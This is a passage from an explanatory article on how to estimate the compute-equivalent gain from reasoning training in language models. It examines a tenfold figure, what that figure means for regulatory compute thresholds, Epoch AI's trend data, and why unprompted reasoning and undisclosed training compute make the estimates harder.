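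In his post, he gives the gain as "10x" and names the three benchmarks, so readers can see that it doesn't cover every task. He omits the range of 1 to 100, the uncertain pairings and the restriction to early reasoning models. He warns that training compute for most closed models is an estimate with wide error bars, but he presents this as a limitation of his own analysis, not of the tenfold figure.

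The missing range matters a great deal for a compute threshold. With a gain of 10, a reasoning model pretrained just below the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold would match an unenhanced model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. With the full Claude range, the equivalent could be anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Both figures assume that the gain carries over to a model with about a fortieth of GPT-4o's estimated compute, which the study did not test in either model family.

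Ruiloba Portilla bases his conclusion that thresholds remain useful on his own comparison of scores, training compute and output length, not on the tenfold figure. In that comparison, longer answers brought diminishing returns, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given length. He reports that saving a factor of 10 in training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. But the token counts he gives for GPQA Diamond, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. On those counts, replacing training compute with longer answers takes somewhat less inference compute than his summary suggests.

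### Can the method keep up with newer models?

Epoch AI doesn't seem to have updated the estimate. Its *AI software progress*, a list of its work on the subject with entries up to September 2026, includes no later study of the gain from reasoning. It has instead published a comparison that doesn't require compute figures. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best score on its combined capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

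That comparison can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain without knowing how many index points a tenfold increase in pretraining adds for non-reasoning models. It also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, since the models differ in their data and pretraining too. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in a separate analysis, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

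Published compute figures are no longer enough to apply the method to leading closed models. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its way of inferring compute from scores fails when a model uses extra compute to answer. Public information about reasoning training is also limited. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1. This almost certainly refers to reasoning training, but the amount for o1 is unknown. For more open models, estimates of the compute used in reinforcement learning range from less than 0.01 per cent of pretraining compute for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning to about 20 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

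The amount of compute used for reasoning training matters because the definition of compute-equivalent gain divides by pretraining compute alone. This made little difference when reasoning training added little compute. But Ord notes that a July 2025 chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had used about as much compute as pretraining. For such a model, a tenfold gain over pretraining compute would be only a fivefold gain over total training compute.

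Models without reasoning enhancements are also becoming rarer. GPT-5 can't extend the baseline from earlier GPT models, because OpenAI used post-training to make it outperform GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) points out that some flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off. Models that do have a switch often keep reasoning when it is off.

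Models may reason before answering even when asked for only a final answer. In the same study, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so on 41 per cent of GSM8K questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 27 per cent, and the largest Mistral model on none. This unprompted reasoning raised the baseline scores and shrank the measured gain from chain-of-thought. If larger models in a family reason unprompted more often, as in the Llama pair, the baseline curve also becomes steeper, which lowers the compute-equivalent gain further. Researchers can prevent written reasoning by supplying the start of the model's reply and limiting its length, but this can change some models' answers in other ways.

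Open models still allow narrower estimates. OpenAI's gpt-oss models come in two sizes whose estimated training compute differs about ninefold, and Ruiloba Portilla compared both at low and high reasoning effort. With low effort as the unenhanced baseline, the two-point formula r^(Δ/δ), where r is 9, gives the gain from high effort. This measures only the value of longer thinking, since both models have already had reasoning training, and it rests on two sizes. The result would also depend heavily on the benchmark. For the same proportional increase in output, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one on SciCode, which tests scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which tests tool-using agents.
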